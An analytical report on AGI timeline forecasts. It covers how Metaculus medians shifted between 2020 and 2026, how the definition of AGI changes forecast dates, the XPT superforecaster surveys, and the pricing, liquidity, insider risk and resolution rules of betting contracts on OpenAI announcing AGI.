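The timing of the drift doesn't fit the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 well, although the model disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The median for Anthony's question moved earlier, from 2 May 2027 in July to 16 April 2027 in September. The larger move to a later date came in October.

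By March 2026, the median was moving earlier again. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy of the general question's page from 26 February, when the median was April 2033. In a copy Longterm Wiki stored on 15 March, it was September 2032. The median was November 2030 by 26 October and April 2030 by early December.

That last date, 15 April 2030, is eleven days later than the February 2025 median. The forecast had returned to almost the same date after nearly two years, so it now put AGI three years and four months away instead of a little over five years. The general question's distribution had also narrowed, with its middle half covering eleven and a half years in February 2025 and eight and a half in the October 2026 reading on Metaculus. Forecasters had lowered the chance of both a very early arrival and a long wait.

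AI progress is a plausible reason for the return. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with various groups' predictions and found that most had expected too little. Those 18 months began in about April 2025, so the Metaculus dates were drifting later while AI was progressing faster than most forecasts. In hindsight the drift looks like a mistake, at least for the parts of the questions that concern reasoning and coding. It is harder to judge for the model car, since robotics could have fallen behind even while everything else sped up.

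### Did model releases cause the moves?

The case that AI announcements moved the forecast is strongest for April 2022. In the two weeks before the drop, DeepMind published Chinchilla, which showed that developers could get better language models from the same amount of computing; Google announced PaLM, a very large language model; and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which produced pictures from written descriptions. In May, DeepMind followed with Gato, a single network trained on hundreds of tasks, including Atari games. Gato was directly relevant to the Metaculus question, which requires one system to pass every test.

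Even this shift has other explanations. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* points out that forecasters had cut their estimate of the time until AGI from about 20 years to about 10, although the previous decade had contained four or five equally exciting advances. Early that month, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had also published a despairing post on LessWrong, a forum that many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read. The post frightened people, though it contained no new evidence about when AGI would arrive.

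New forecasters may have mattered more than either. The economist Basil Halperin noted in a comment on Leong's post that the number of people forecasting on the weak question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. Under the weighting formula that Metaculus now publishes, the newest 70 of 354 forecasts hold about seven-eighths of the total weight. Many older users were surely updating at the same time, so the newcomers' share of the weight must have been smaller. But if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to sign up during a week of exciting news, the median can fall by years even if no existing forecaster changes their mind.

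The same effect could have contributed to the fall in early 2025, when the number of forecasters on the general question rose from 1,437 to 1,499. The newest 62 of 1,499 forecasts carry a little over half of the weight. A published median alone doesn't show whether forecasters changed their minds or the group of forecasters changed. Finding out would require following the same users over time.

The forecast on the general question may have shifted before the famous releases came out. Gwern placed the break in the question's graph at about December 2021, before any of them, and asked what could have happened that month. Another commenter suggested early work on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning step by step, but added that the data were too noisy to identify a particular month.

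A fair test of whether AI releases move the forecasts would also count the releases that didn't. OpenAI released the first DALL-E in January 2021, and the weak question's date moved about a decade later over that year. ChatGPT probably changed public opinion about AI more than any other product, yet *The end of the world is getting nearer*, which checked the date nine days after the release, judged that it had moved the forecast "not by much". This is only an impression, because the post's previous reading was five months old. But Metaculus forecasters had been following language models for years and may have learned little from a new interface to one. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 during 2024, and the general question's date ended the year almost exactly where it had been in May.

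Companies now release a major model every few weeks, so almost any change in the forecast will come shortly after a release. The 2026 record also has no readings of the general question between mid-March and late October, so the median could have reached 2030 well before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

Metaculus's own pages explain little about why the dates moved. Users can post and vote on "key factors" that would bring AGI sooner or later. In the copy from February 2026, a failure of funding for AI companies was marked as making AGI arrive earlier, with 14 votes, and reliable AI agents as making it arrive later. Users or the site seem to have reversed these labels. Metaculus has relaxed some of the tests in both questions since 2020, which should have made the forecast dates earlier even if nobody's view of AI had changed.

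### "From 50 years to five"

The most popular summary of this history is that Metaculus's forecast for AGI fell from 50 years away to five in about four years. The general question's readings can be turned into waiting times to check it:

| Date of reading | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| Early 2022 | Mid-2057 | 35 |
| April 2022 | 2045 | 23 |
| By July 2023 | October 2031 | 8 |
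| December 2024 | January 2032 | 7 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | 4 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 |

The claim is accurate for the general question if it covers late 2020 to early 2025, but both endpoints make the fall look larger. The starting figure comes from the question's first months, when few people could have forecast on it, and the final one comes from a low point that lasted less than a year. The same comparison made in October 2025 would have shown a fall from 50 years to eight.

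The 45-year drop in the predicted time until AGI was uneven. About 42 years of it had occurred by July 2023, including 27 since early 2022. From mid-2023 to the end of 2025, the median date moved about two years further into the future. Around five of the 45 years were simply time passing, since a forecast that stayed at 2070 would have been 50 years away in 2020 and 45 in 2025.

The forecast time to AGI on the weak question also fell, from 30 years in early 2020 to about two at the end of 2024. Some people compare the general question's earlier figure of 50 years with the weak question's later figure of two, which makes the change look larger than it was on either question.

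In February 2025, when the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 4 April 2030, about five years away, the upper quartile was April 2038. The community therefore gave a one-in-four chance that AGI would take more than 13 years, so the five-year median did not mean that forecasters were confident of AGI by 2030. The five-year figure was out of date by December 2026, when the median was less than three and a half years away.

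## How much does the definition of AGI change the forecast date?

On Metaculus in October 2026, the forecast dates for the weak AGI question and the general AI question were about three years apart. Definitions mattered far more among the superforecasters in the 2022 XPT. They thought AI would more likely than not pass a set of four tests by 2070, but gave it less than a 4% chance of setting off an enormous economic boom by then.

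Measuring the effect of the definition requires the same forecasters to answer under each one. Otherwise a later date may only mean that a more sceptical group answered. Metaculus and the XPT both come fairly close to this comparison, though neither is perfect.

### Weak and general AI on the same day

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) reports that on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median was 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI. By October 2026, that twelve-year gap had shrunk to a little over three years. The table shows how far away each median date was on the day it was recorded.

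| Date of reading | Wait for weak AGI | Wait for general AI | Gap | General wait ÷ weak wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 5 to 6 years | 17 to 18 years | 12 years | About 3 |
| March 2023 | 2 years | 10 years | 8 years | About 5 |
| October 2025 | 2 years | 7.6 years | 5.7 years | About 4 |
| March 2026 | 2.1 years | 6.4 years | 4.3 years | About 3 |
| October 2026 | 0.9 years | 4 years | 3.2 years | Almost 5 |

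The gap in years fell by almost three-quarters, but the last column shows no clear trend. Forecasters have consistently expected general AI to take three to five times as long as weak AGI. If they decide that AI is advancing twice as fast as they thought, both waits and the gap between them halve, even if nobody has changed their mind about how much harder the second set of tests is. Expectations of faster progress probably account for most of the narrowing.

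The last year of the record looks different. The median for Anthony's weak AGI question moved later, to 11 April 2028, in March 2026 and then returned to roughly where it had been the previous autumn, while the median for general AI moved about two and a half years earlier. If the main obstacle to resolving the weak AGI question is that nobody has staged the tests, faster AI progress does little to bring its date forward, but it can still help a great deal with assembling a model car, which the general AI question requires.

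The two Metaculus questions have about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, and many people have presumably answered both, but the groups aren't identical. A Manifold market that copies the criteria of Metaculus's general AI question gives some idea of how much the forecast date depends on who is forecasting. In April 2026 the market's expected year was 2036, about four years later than the Metaculus median in March. Part of that gap arises because Manifold shows an average, which a long right tail pulls later than the median. The market also had only about two dozen traders. Still, the gap between the platforms was about as large as the gap between the two Metaculus questions.

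### What the XPT's follow-up survey found

The XPT asked when there would be an "advanced AI" that could pass four tests. Three of them closely resemble tests in Metaculus's general AI question: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, exam questions and programming problems. The fourth was playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which replaced Metaculus's test of assembling a model car. Hadshar therefore places the XPT question between Metaculus's two questions in difficulty. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2060.

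After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers asked participants about two broader targets, AGI and transformative AI. They counted AI as AGI if it was cheap and could replace human workers completely, or if it changed the world as profoundly as that would. For transformative AI, world output in one year has to be more than 15% above the highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery from a recession wouldn't count by itself. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year.

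| Target | Superforecasters | All experts | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the four tests | 50% by 2060 (32–34 people) | 50% by 2046 (23–24) | Tournament |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 (27–32) | 46% by 2050, 85% by 2100 (12–15) | Tournament |
| AI can replace human labour | 13% by 2070 (78) | 25% by 2070 (59) | Follow-up |
| World output grows by over 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 (78) | 16% by 2070 (58) | Follow-up |

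The superforecasters gave two figures for the verdict of Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and a straight line between those figures gives about 42% by 2070. So their chance of "AGI" by 2070 was over 50%, about 42%, 13% or 3.8%, depending on the definition.

A forecaster can hold all four views without contradiction. A system might pass exams and a Turing test but be unable to lay bricks, or it might cost more than the workers it could replace. Even cheap and capable AI might not produce 15% growth if companies adopt it slowly or the economy runs short of something such as energy.

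Metaculus users seem to see a similar distinction. They expect AGI much sooner than the superforecasters did, but they think world economic growth of 15% is unlikely within five years of its arrival. In October 2026, their median growth forecast for five years after AGI was 7.4%, with an upper quartile of 11.6%. Their median forecast for the share of Americans with jobs at that point was about 40%, compared with roughly 60% today. Only 35 people had answered the growth question and 28 the employment question.

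The XPT comparison has serious weaknesses. The tournament rewarded accuracy and had participants discuss their forecasts in teams. The follow-up survey did neither, so people may have answered it quickly. OpenAI also released ChatGPT during the survey, though that should have made people expect AGI sooner, not later.

The samples differ too. Hadshar compared the survey answers with the tournament forecasts of people who had completed both, but this only partly solves the problem. At most 34 superforecasters had forecast the date of advanced AI in the tournament, while 78 answered the survey, so most of the survey respondents had skipped the tournament question, perhaps because they were less interested in AI.

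The tournament and the survey both asked for the chance of 15% growth by 2100, which allows a rough check. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, so the change of setting and sample hardly affected it. This suggests that the wording caused most of the fall from over 50% to 3.8%. The check is weaker for the 13% figure, because an answer that starts near zero has little room to fall. It doesn't support the same conclusion for the domain experts, whose median went from 25% among five people to 5% among 23.

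Some of the answers were also inconsistent:

- Superforecasters gave 15% growth a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100. This is impossible, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Domain experts gave 15% and 5%. Because the same number of people answered both questions, at least some of them must have given the later deadline a lower chance.
- About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, which means by 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Some may have had a looser idea of AGI in mind when they answered the second question.

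Asking indirectly also gave a very different result. Hadshar put some of the superforecasters' tournament forecasts into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. The model gave about a 35% chance by 2070, roughly nine times the 3.8% superforecasters gave when asked directly. It still used Cotra's estimate of how much computing power the training would take, so the 35% isn't the superforecasters' own view. But the gap is a reason not to treat 3.8% as a precise measurement of what they believed.

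The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. These superforecasters thought that AI would pass difficult tests long before it could replace human labour, and that explosive growth was even less likely.

### The arithmetic of several conditions

A question with four conditions can resolve only once AI has met the last of them. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which AI first meets each condition, the earliest possible resolution date is:

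T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

Suppose each condition has a 50% chance of being met by 2030. If the conditions are independent, meaning that progress on one says nothing about the others, the chance that AI meets all four by then is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

That is only 6.25%. If the conditions move together, so that a single advance satisfies all of them at once, the joint chance is 50%. For independent conditions to have a joint chance of 50%, each one needs a chance p such that:

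p⁴ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.84

When a question requires an AI to meet several conditions, two forecasters can agree about each condition and still give dates years apart, because they disagree about how closely the conditions are linked. Suppose there are four conditions, each with a median of 2030 and an 84% chance of being met by 2036. The median for the whole question is 2030 if the conditions are all met at the same time, and about 2036 if they are independent.

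Requiring several conditions delays the forecast date less as AI meets them one by one. When two independent, equally likely conditions remain, each needs about a 71% chance for the joint chance to reach 50%. When one remains, the date for the question is the date for that condition. In late 2026, exam scores no longer delay either Metaculus question, so each date depends mostly on two remaining tests. This may be another reason the gap between the dates narrowed.

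The requirements are partly correlated. Progress on exams and programming problems probably moves together, because the same language models keep improving at both. Assembling a model car depends partly on hardware and on data about physical movement, so robotics could lag. Whether anyone organises a two-hour Turing test depends little on what AI can do.

One XPT team argued in its discussion summary that probably nobody would build a system for exactly these four tests, so the world might have to wait for a more powerful system that could pass them as a by-product. Even then, the team thought, proving that it could play Montezuma's Revenge "might not be top priority". Another team worried that researchers would pick a different game and the question would never resolve. By contrast, a team cited DeepMind's Gato as evidence that a single system could already handle very different tasks.

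Forecasts for individual tests can help show which one forecasters expect AI to pass last. In November 2025, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was 29 April 2026 for an AI that learns the game in under 30 minutes. The weak AGI question allows 100 hours, yet its median at about that time was October 2027. If the same people made both forecasts, they must have expected AI to meet some other requirement last. But only 62 people had answered the question about the game, and it doesn't require the AI to do anything else.

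Both AGI questions require a single "unified" system to pass all four tests, so the real date can be later than the formula gives. Several programs could between them pass all four tests by 2028 without any one program passing more than two.

A question with several conditions also gives no credit for partial success. On Metaculus, a system that passes three of four tests leaves the question open, and forecasters who correctly predicted those three passes earn nothing for them until it resolves. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, does give partial credit when it grades its own predictions. It judges a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest. The 2026 edition counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

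### Five ways to decide that AGI has arrived

Test batteries like Metaculus's are one option. A question can also depend on AI's economic effects, on the opinion of a named person, on a company's statement or on agreement among experts. Each can go wrong in several ways:

| Criterion | Resolves too early if | Resolves too late if | Never resolves if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test battery | A system passes the tests but can't do most jobs | One test lags far behind the others | Nobody runs the tests |
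| Economic substitution | Something other than AI causes the boom | Companies and regulators adopt AI slowly | People keep insisting on human workers |
| A named judge's verdict | An impressive demonstration wins the judge over | The judge keeps raising the standard | The judge dies or stops commenting |
| A company's announcement | The company wants publicity | A contract or regulation gives it reason to wait | The company avoids the term |
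| A panel's agreement | The panel consists of enthusiasts | A few sceptics hold out | Nobody convenes the panel |

Economic criteria for AGI come closest to what most people care about, but they measure adoption as well as ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages: a capability exists, businesses deploy it, and society changes measurably as a result. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Even so, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

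In October 2026 Todd noted that AI had exceeded most forecasts of its capabilities, but that large effects on GDP and employment had not yet appeared. Someone using an economic definition could reasonably say that AGI was still a long way off, even as models solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

A named judge can spot a system that passes every test through some trick, which a fixed list of tests cannot do. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology. One XPT team gave the difficulty of "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as one reason for its low forecast. Bostrom also may not live long enough to judge a forecast for 2100, the year he would turn 127.

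Company announcements are much easier to verify. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved "no". Nobody had to measure GPT-5's intelligence to settle it, so the result reveals little about how capable GPT-5 was, and forecasts on such questions are largely about a company's incentives.

If a question resolves by expert agreement, it has to specify who counts as an expert. Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 required the agreement of "industry experts" without naming any. One user wanted to bet but rejected that rule because they considered industry experts biased.

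Some definitions avoid a single threshold. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten areas of human cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception, and give a system a percentage score. The RAND report quotes scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Unlike a yes-or-no question, a score shows partial progress, but a forecaster who wants a date still has to choose which score counts as AGI.

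### Are narrow criteria worth using?

The RAND report argues that platform forecasts are probably too early for AGI in a broader sense because their criteria are narrow. Platforms need conditions they can verify, and a short list of verifiable tasks is easier for an AI to do than everything people do.

This is right about exams and short programming problems, but less convincing for robotics or for tests that nobody has run. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the general AI criteria are too strict because they include a robotics test, but too lenient because they leave out long projects and original scientific ideas. These two faults shift the date in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so a reader can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

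The best argument for narrow criteria is that predictions without them are hard to grade. The last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade it a year later, since the report doesn't define AGI. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, which specifies both how well AI must perform non-physical work and how much it may cost. If forecasters also grade their own undefined predictions, a correct result is very weak evidence that they forecast well.

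Narrow criteria also protect a forecast from changes in how people use the term "AGI". A question that relied on the term's general meaning could have ended in an argument about whether Huang and Brockman were right in September 2026. But precise wording doesn't make people think carefully. The XPT's growth threshold was about as precise as a criterion can be, and respondents still gave impossible answers.

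A shared definition also shows how much people really disagree. According to the RAND report, people with similar training looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. In the XPT, for example, one team noted that the tournament's four tests were easier than those in Metaculus's general AI question, which then had a median of 2043, but still thought Metaculus was too optimistic. When the tournament closed, the superforecasters' date for the easier tests was 20 years later than Metaculus's date for the harder ones. The difference in wording alone should have made the superforecasters' date earlier.

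Comparisons of forecasts can easily obscure these differences in definition. The summary table by 80,000 Hours lists the XPT superforecasters as using the same definition as Metaculus, although the XPT question had no robotics test. It does the same for a 2023 forecast by Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, whose question required only an adversarial Turing test, but against an unusually capable person with access to experts. Metaculus and the XPT superforecasters disagree more than it appears from the table, because the XPT superforecasters gave a later date for an easier target.

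## What do betting markets say about AGI, and what do their prices mean?

The main real-money contracts on AGI pay if OpenAI says it has built AGI, whatever its systems can do. In the spring of 2026, traders put the chance of such an announcement at about 15% before 2027 and 44% before 2030. Both figures come from small markets, and the second is less precise than it looks because traders would have to lock up their money for years to correct it.

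### The main contracts

Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* pays $1 per "Yes" share if OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. The rules don't define AGI. The contract settles mainly on official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts.

Kalshi's rules are even shorter. They require OpenAI to announce that it has "attained AGI" by the deadline and add only "Outcome verified from OpenAI", according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page for trading the contract through the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare.

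Several sites track Polymarket's prices and trades. The figures below for its two contracts come from Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*

| Exchange | "Yes" pays if OpenAI announces AGI | Price of "Yes" | Date of price | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
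| Polymarket | By the end of 2025 | 0.1 cents (paid "No") | Last trades | $358,000 |
| Polymarket | By the end of 2026 | 14 cents | 11 May 2026 | – |
| Polymarket | By the end of 2026 | 12 cents | 3 June 2026 | $78,000 |
| Kalshi | Before 2027 | 15 cents | April 2026 | – |
| Kalshi | Before 2028 | 26 cents | April 2026 | – |
| Kalshi | Before 2030 | 44 cents | April 2026 | – |

Taken at face value, the Kalshi prices imply a fairly steady chance of an announcement each year if none has come before. They imply an 85% chance that OpenAI makes no announcement before 2027, and an 11% chance that it makes one during 2027. So if 2026 passes without an announcement, the chance for 2027 is 11 in 85, or about 13%. The same calculation also gives about 13% a year for 2028 and 2029. Traders apparently didn't see any one of those years as especially likely to bring the announcement.

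The price of a bet that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026 hardly moved for months. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance at 11% to 15%. By June, with seven months left, Polymarket's price was still 12 cents. If traders had thought an announcement equally likely in every month of 2026, the price should have fallen to about 7 or 8 cents. Either they had come to expect an announcement sooner, or too few people were trading to bring the price down.

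These prices also predate the most relevant news. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave TIME an interview that Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) took to mean that OpenAI would declare AGI internally by December. In September, Greg Brockman said that AGI was here.

Kalshi has also listed a contract on whether any company will announce AGI before 2027, which is harder to settle because more people's remarks could count. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in August that AGI had been achieved for many tasks. He pointed to an Nvidia system with a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with Nvidia software that preserved the model's memory and redirected it when it got stuck. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected that the perfect score was on the public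 demonstration games, not the benchmark itself. Whoever settles the contract would have to decide whether "for many tasks" is enough, and whether Nvidia can announce an achievement that depends on another company's model.

### A company's decision to use a word

An announcement contract is a bet on what a company will say, so OpenAI could settle one by calling a modest product AGI. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* described a plan to combine several of OpenAI's language models and offer the result as "AGI".

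Traders can disagree about what a market requires for a "yes". Manifold's play-money market *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* was based on a podcast host's self-described low-confidence prediction. One user argued that OpenAI couldn't declare AGI until it had made $100 billion in profit. Another replied that for the market to resolve "yes", "they just have to claim it".

Altman's remarks show how unclear a claim to have built AGI can be. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* criticizes AGI as a buzzword whose meaning changes each time an executive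 uses it.

### What OpenAI gains by declaring AGI

For several years, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft gave it a financial reason to declare AGI. According to The Verge, deals from 2023 tied OpenAI exclusively to Microsoft until OpenAI officially declared that it had achieved AGI, so a declaration could have freed it from its largest partner. But Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits, a difficult standard for OpenAI to meet, since it was losing money at the time.

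In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This made a premature announcement less useful to OpenAI, since Microsoft would lose nothing until the panel agreed. The betting contracts never required the panel's approval, but Polymarket's *OpenAI宣布已在2027年之前實現AGI ?*, a Chinese-language version of the contract's page from May 2026, cited the lack of independent verification as a reason for the low price.

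*Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reported the end of the AGI agreement on 27 April 2026. In its summary, Polymarket described a renegotiated deal without the payment terms that AGI would have triggered, and treated this as a sign that no breakthrough was close. That doesn't follow, because companies might also remove such terms if AGI seemed close and neither wanted a lawsuit over what the word means.

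The new deal makes an announcement less likely because OpenAI no longer gains anything from Microsoft by declaring AGI, but Microsoft also has less reason to contest a declaration. OpenAI's other motives probably matter more now. 新智元 argues that OpenAI has to declare AGI before it goes public in 2027, because a larger and profitable rival will have listed first. But a company preparing to go public also has legal reasons to avoid claims it can't defend. Both pressures could change the market price even if the abilities of OpenAI's models stay the same.

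### The cost of waiting

A dollar paid in three years is worth less than a dollar today. At 4% interest, its value now is:

1 ÷ 1.04³ ≈ 0.89

Suppose a "Yes" share with three years to run costs 45 cents, about the price of Kalshi's 2030 contract, and the exchange pays no interest on the position. A trader who believes the chance is p values the share at 0.89p, so buying "Yes" makes sense only if:

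0.89p > 0.45, so p > 51%

A "No" share costs 55 cents and pays if OpenAI makes no announcement. Buying it makes sense only if:

0.89 × (1 − p) > 0.55, so p < 38%

Anyone who puts the chance between 38% and 51% does better to keep their money in the bank. The price can therefore stay at 45 cents even if nearly every informed person thinks the chance is 40%, or if they all think it is 50%. The width of this no-trade band depends on the interest rate and the wait, but not on the price. For a wait of T years at an annual interest rate r, the width is (1 + r)^T − 1, or 12.5 percentage points in this example.

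| Price of "Yes" | Time to deadline | Return available elsewhere | Beliefs at which neither side is worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cents | 7 months | 4% | 10% to 12% |
| 45 cents | 3 years | 4% | 38% to 51% |
| 45 cents | 3 years | 10% | 27% to 60% |
| 50 cents | 10 years | 4% | 26% to 74% |

The cost of waiting hardly affects the price of a contract that ends within months, but a ten-year contract priced at 50 cents would provide very little information about the event's probability. A market on AGI by 2050 would be nearly useless on these terms.

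The top of the band is a little too high, because "Yes" pays soon after an announcement, while "No" pays only at the deadline. If a trader expects any announcement to come about halfway through the three years, "Yes" is worth buying when they think its probability is above 48%, rather than 51%.

The cost of waiting for a payout tends to keep prices too high for unlikely events. Suppose a few enthusiasts hold the price of a three-year contract at 12 cents. A sceptic who puts the chance at 2% values a "No" share at about 87 cents (0.98 × 0.89, where 0.89 is the discount for waiting three years). The share costs 88 cents, so the sceptic has no financial reason to buy it, despite being confident that the market's price is six times too high.

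Interest payments can remove much of this problem. In 2024, Kalshi began paying interest, initially about 4%, on open positions as well as idle cash. Polymarket has offered a similar reward on selected long-running markets. If a trader earns the same 4% on the exchange as in a bank, waiting costs nothing and the band in the example disappears. If the trader expects 10% a year from other investments, the band narrows to between about 35% and 53%. The Kalshi price for 2030 is probably a better guide than the simple calculation suggests, at least for traders who would otherwise hold cash.

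Traders also face a gap between buying and selling prices. In November 2026, in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, "Yes" on one range of values cost 68.3 cents and "No" cost 37.3 cents. Buying both would cost $1.056 and was certain to pay only $1. Even with no waiting cost, a trader who put the chance between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to buy either. The page showed the chance as 66%. Over $300,000 had been traded across the whole market, about four times as much as on the 2026 AGI contract.

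### How little money is at stake

Orrery recorded $10 of trading on Polymarket's 2026 contract on one day in May. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists individual trades from that month worth between $1.61 and about $50, and "Yes" shares sold for 10.6, 11 and 12 cents within a few hours. The 2025 contract was traded more, with about 1,000 traders and 5,290 transactions, but its average transaction was only about $68.

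Bettors have staked far more on other questions than on the AGI contract. The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on a single OpenAI model release. A Fortune headline from July 2026 put Kalshi and Polymarket bets on the football World Cup at $5.7 billion, roughly 73,000 times the AGI contract's total a month earlier.

The usual defence of small markets, that a wrong price attracts people who can profit by correcting it, holds only if the profit is worth their time. Suppose an expert was sure in June 2026 that the true chance was 5% rather than 12%. Spending $5,000 on "No" shares at 88 cents would buy about 5,680 shares and give an expected profit of about $400. About $115 of that would only replace the interest the $5,000 could have earned elsewhere, and an order that large would probably push up the price of "No" before it was complete. Few experts would spend a day studying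 OpenAI's intentions for the remaining profit of under $300.

A thin market is also easy to move, so a jump of a few cents may reflect one person's reaction to a headline. According to Polymarket's summary, a bold remark by Huang briefly raised the odds, although he doesn't work for OpenAI and nothing he says can settle the contract.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the exchanges have mostly failed to offer the important questions, such as whether larger models will lead all the way to AGI. Such questions take years to resolve or are hard to write clear rules for, and sports are more lucrative. When he wrote in early 2026, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

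### People who already know the answer

Some OpenAI employees will know about an AGI announcement days or weeks before the public. The Information reports that companies are scrambling to stop staff from betting on Polymarket and Kalshi with confidential information. Alexander describes a Polymarket trader who correctly answered 22 of 23 questions about which names would rank highest in Google's searches for the year, and made about $1 million. He concludes that the trader was almost certainly a Google insider, but cryptocurrency payments make the trader hard to identify.

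Leaks have similar effects. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reported that the price of a contract on OpenAI releasing GPT-5.5 by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% in a week, after information leaked from the company's coding tool.

Alexander replies that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for everyone who only wants to read the price, since it brings in true information. That argument is strong for the last few days of a contract but much weaker for a forecast of AGI in 2029, because nobody at OpenAI knows what the company will announce three years from now. Even on short contracts, the information may arrive late. The price on María Corina Machado winning the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize jumped from 4% to 73% only twelve hours before the announcement, possibly because a trader had found a draft on the prize's website. Anyone who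 checked the price a day earlier would have missed that information. Outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may also stop trading, which makes the price less accurate in the months when no insider has anything to reveal.

An insider might be able to cause the outcome of an announcement contract as well as foresee it. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet he would say, and later called it trolling. An OpenAI executive could settle an AGI contract just as easily. Because only $78,000 has been traded in total, the winnings would be trivial to someone that senior, but they could tempt a more junior employee who speaks for the company.

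Kalshi also now has a business relationship with OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, described it as OpenAI's first partnership with a regulated betting exchange. The deal was about football, and there is no sign that it has affected any AGI contract. But if OpenAI made an ambiguous statement about AGI, Kalshi's staff would have to rule on it while OpenAI was a business partner.

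### Who decides what counts

A Kalshi staff member settles each contract by judging whether events meet its written rules. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA settle disputes by staking their coins on an answer and voting. Those on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so each voter tries to vote with the majority. The designers expect voters to converge on the truth because it is the most obvious answer for strangers to coordinate on, and because the coin loses value if people stop trusting the votes.

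This usually works. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand, and Alexander thinks that nearly all the famous disputes came from honestly ambiguous rules. Several of them resemble problems that an AGI announcement could cause:

- Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in jackets that some news organisations eventually called suits, and voters changed sides several times before settling on "No". "AGI" is at least as hard to define as "suit", and the Polymarket contract also refers to a consensus of reporting.
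- Kalshi settled a market on the Oscars' television audience using the first figure in the New York Times, although the paper published a higher one the next day. By the same logic, an executive's statement could settle an AGI contract even if the executive withdrew it a few days later, as Altman did with his remark to Forbes.
- Polymarket paid "Yes" on Russia capturing a Ukrainian town because the map named in the rules briefly showed the town as captured. The institute that published the map said the change was unapproved and dismissed an employee. An unauthorised post from an OpenAI account could create the same problem.

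Alexander counts one case as a real failure of the voting system. People who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States pushed for a "Yes" while Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting. An employee recommended "No" with two minutes left, then switched to "Yes" because the vote was already going that way.

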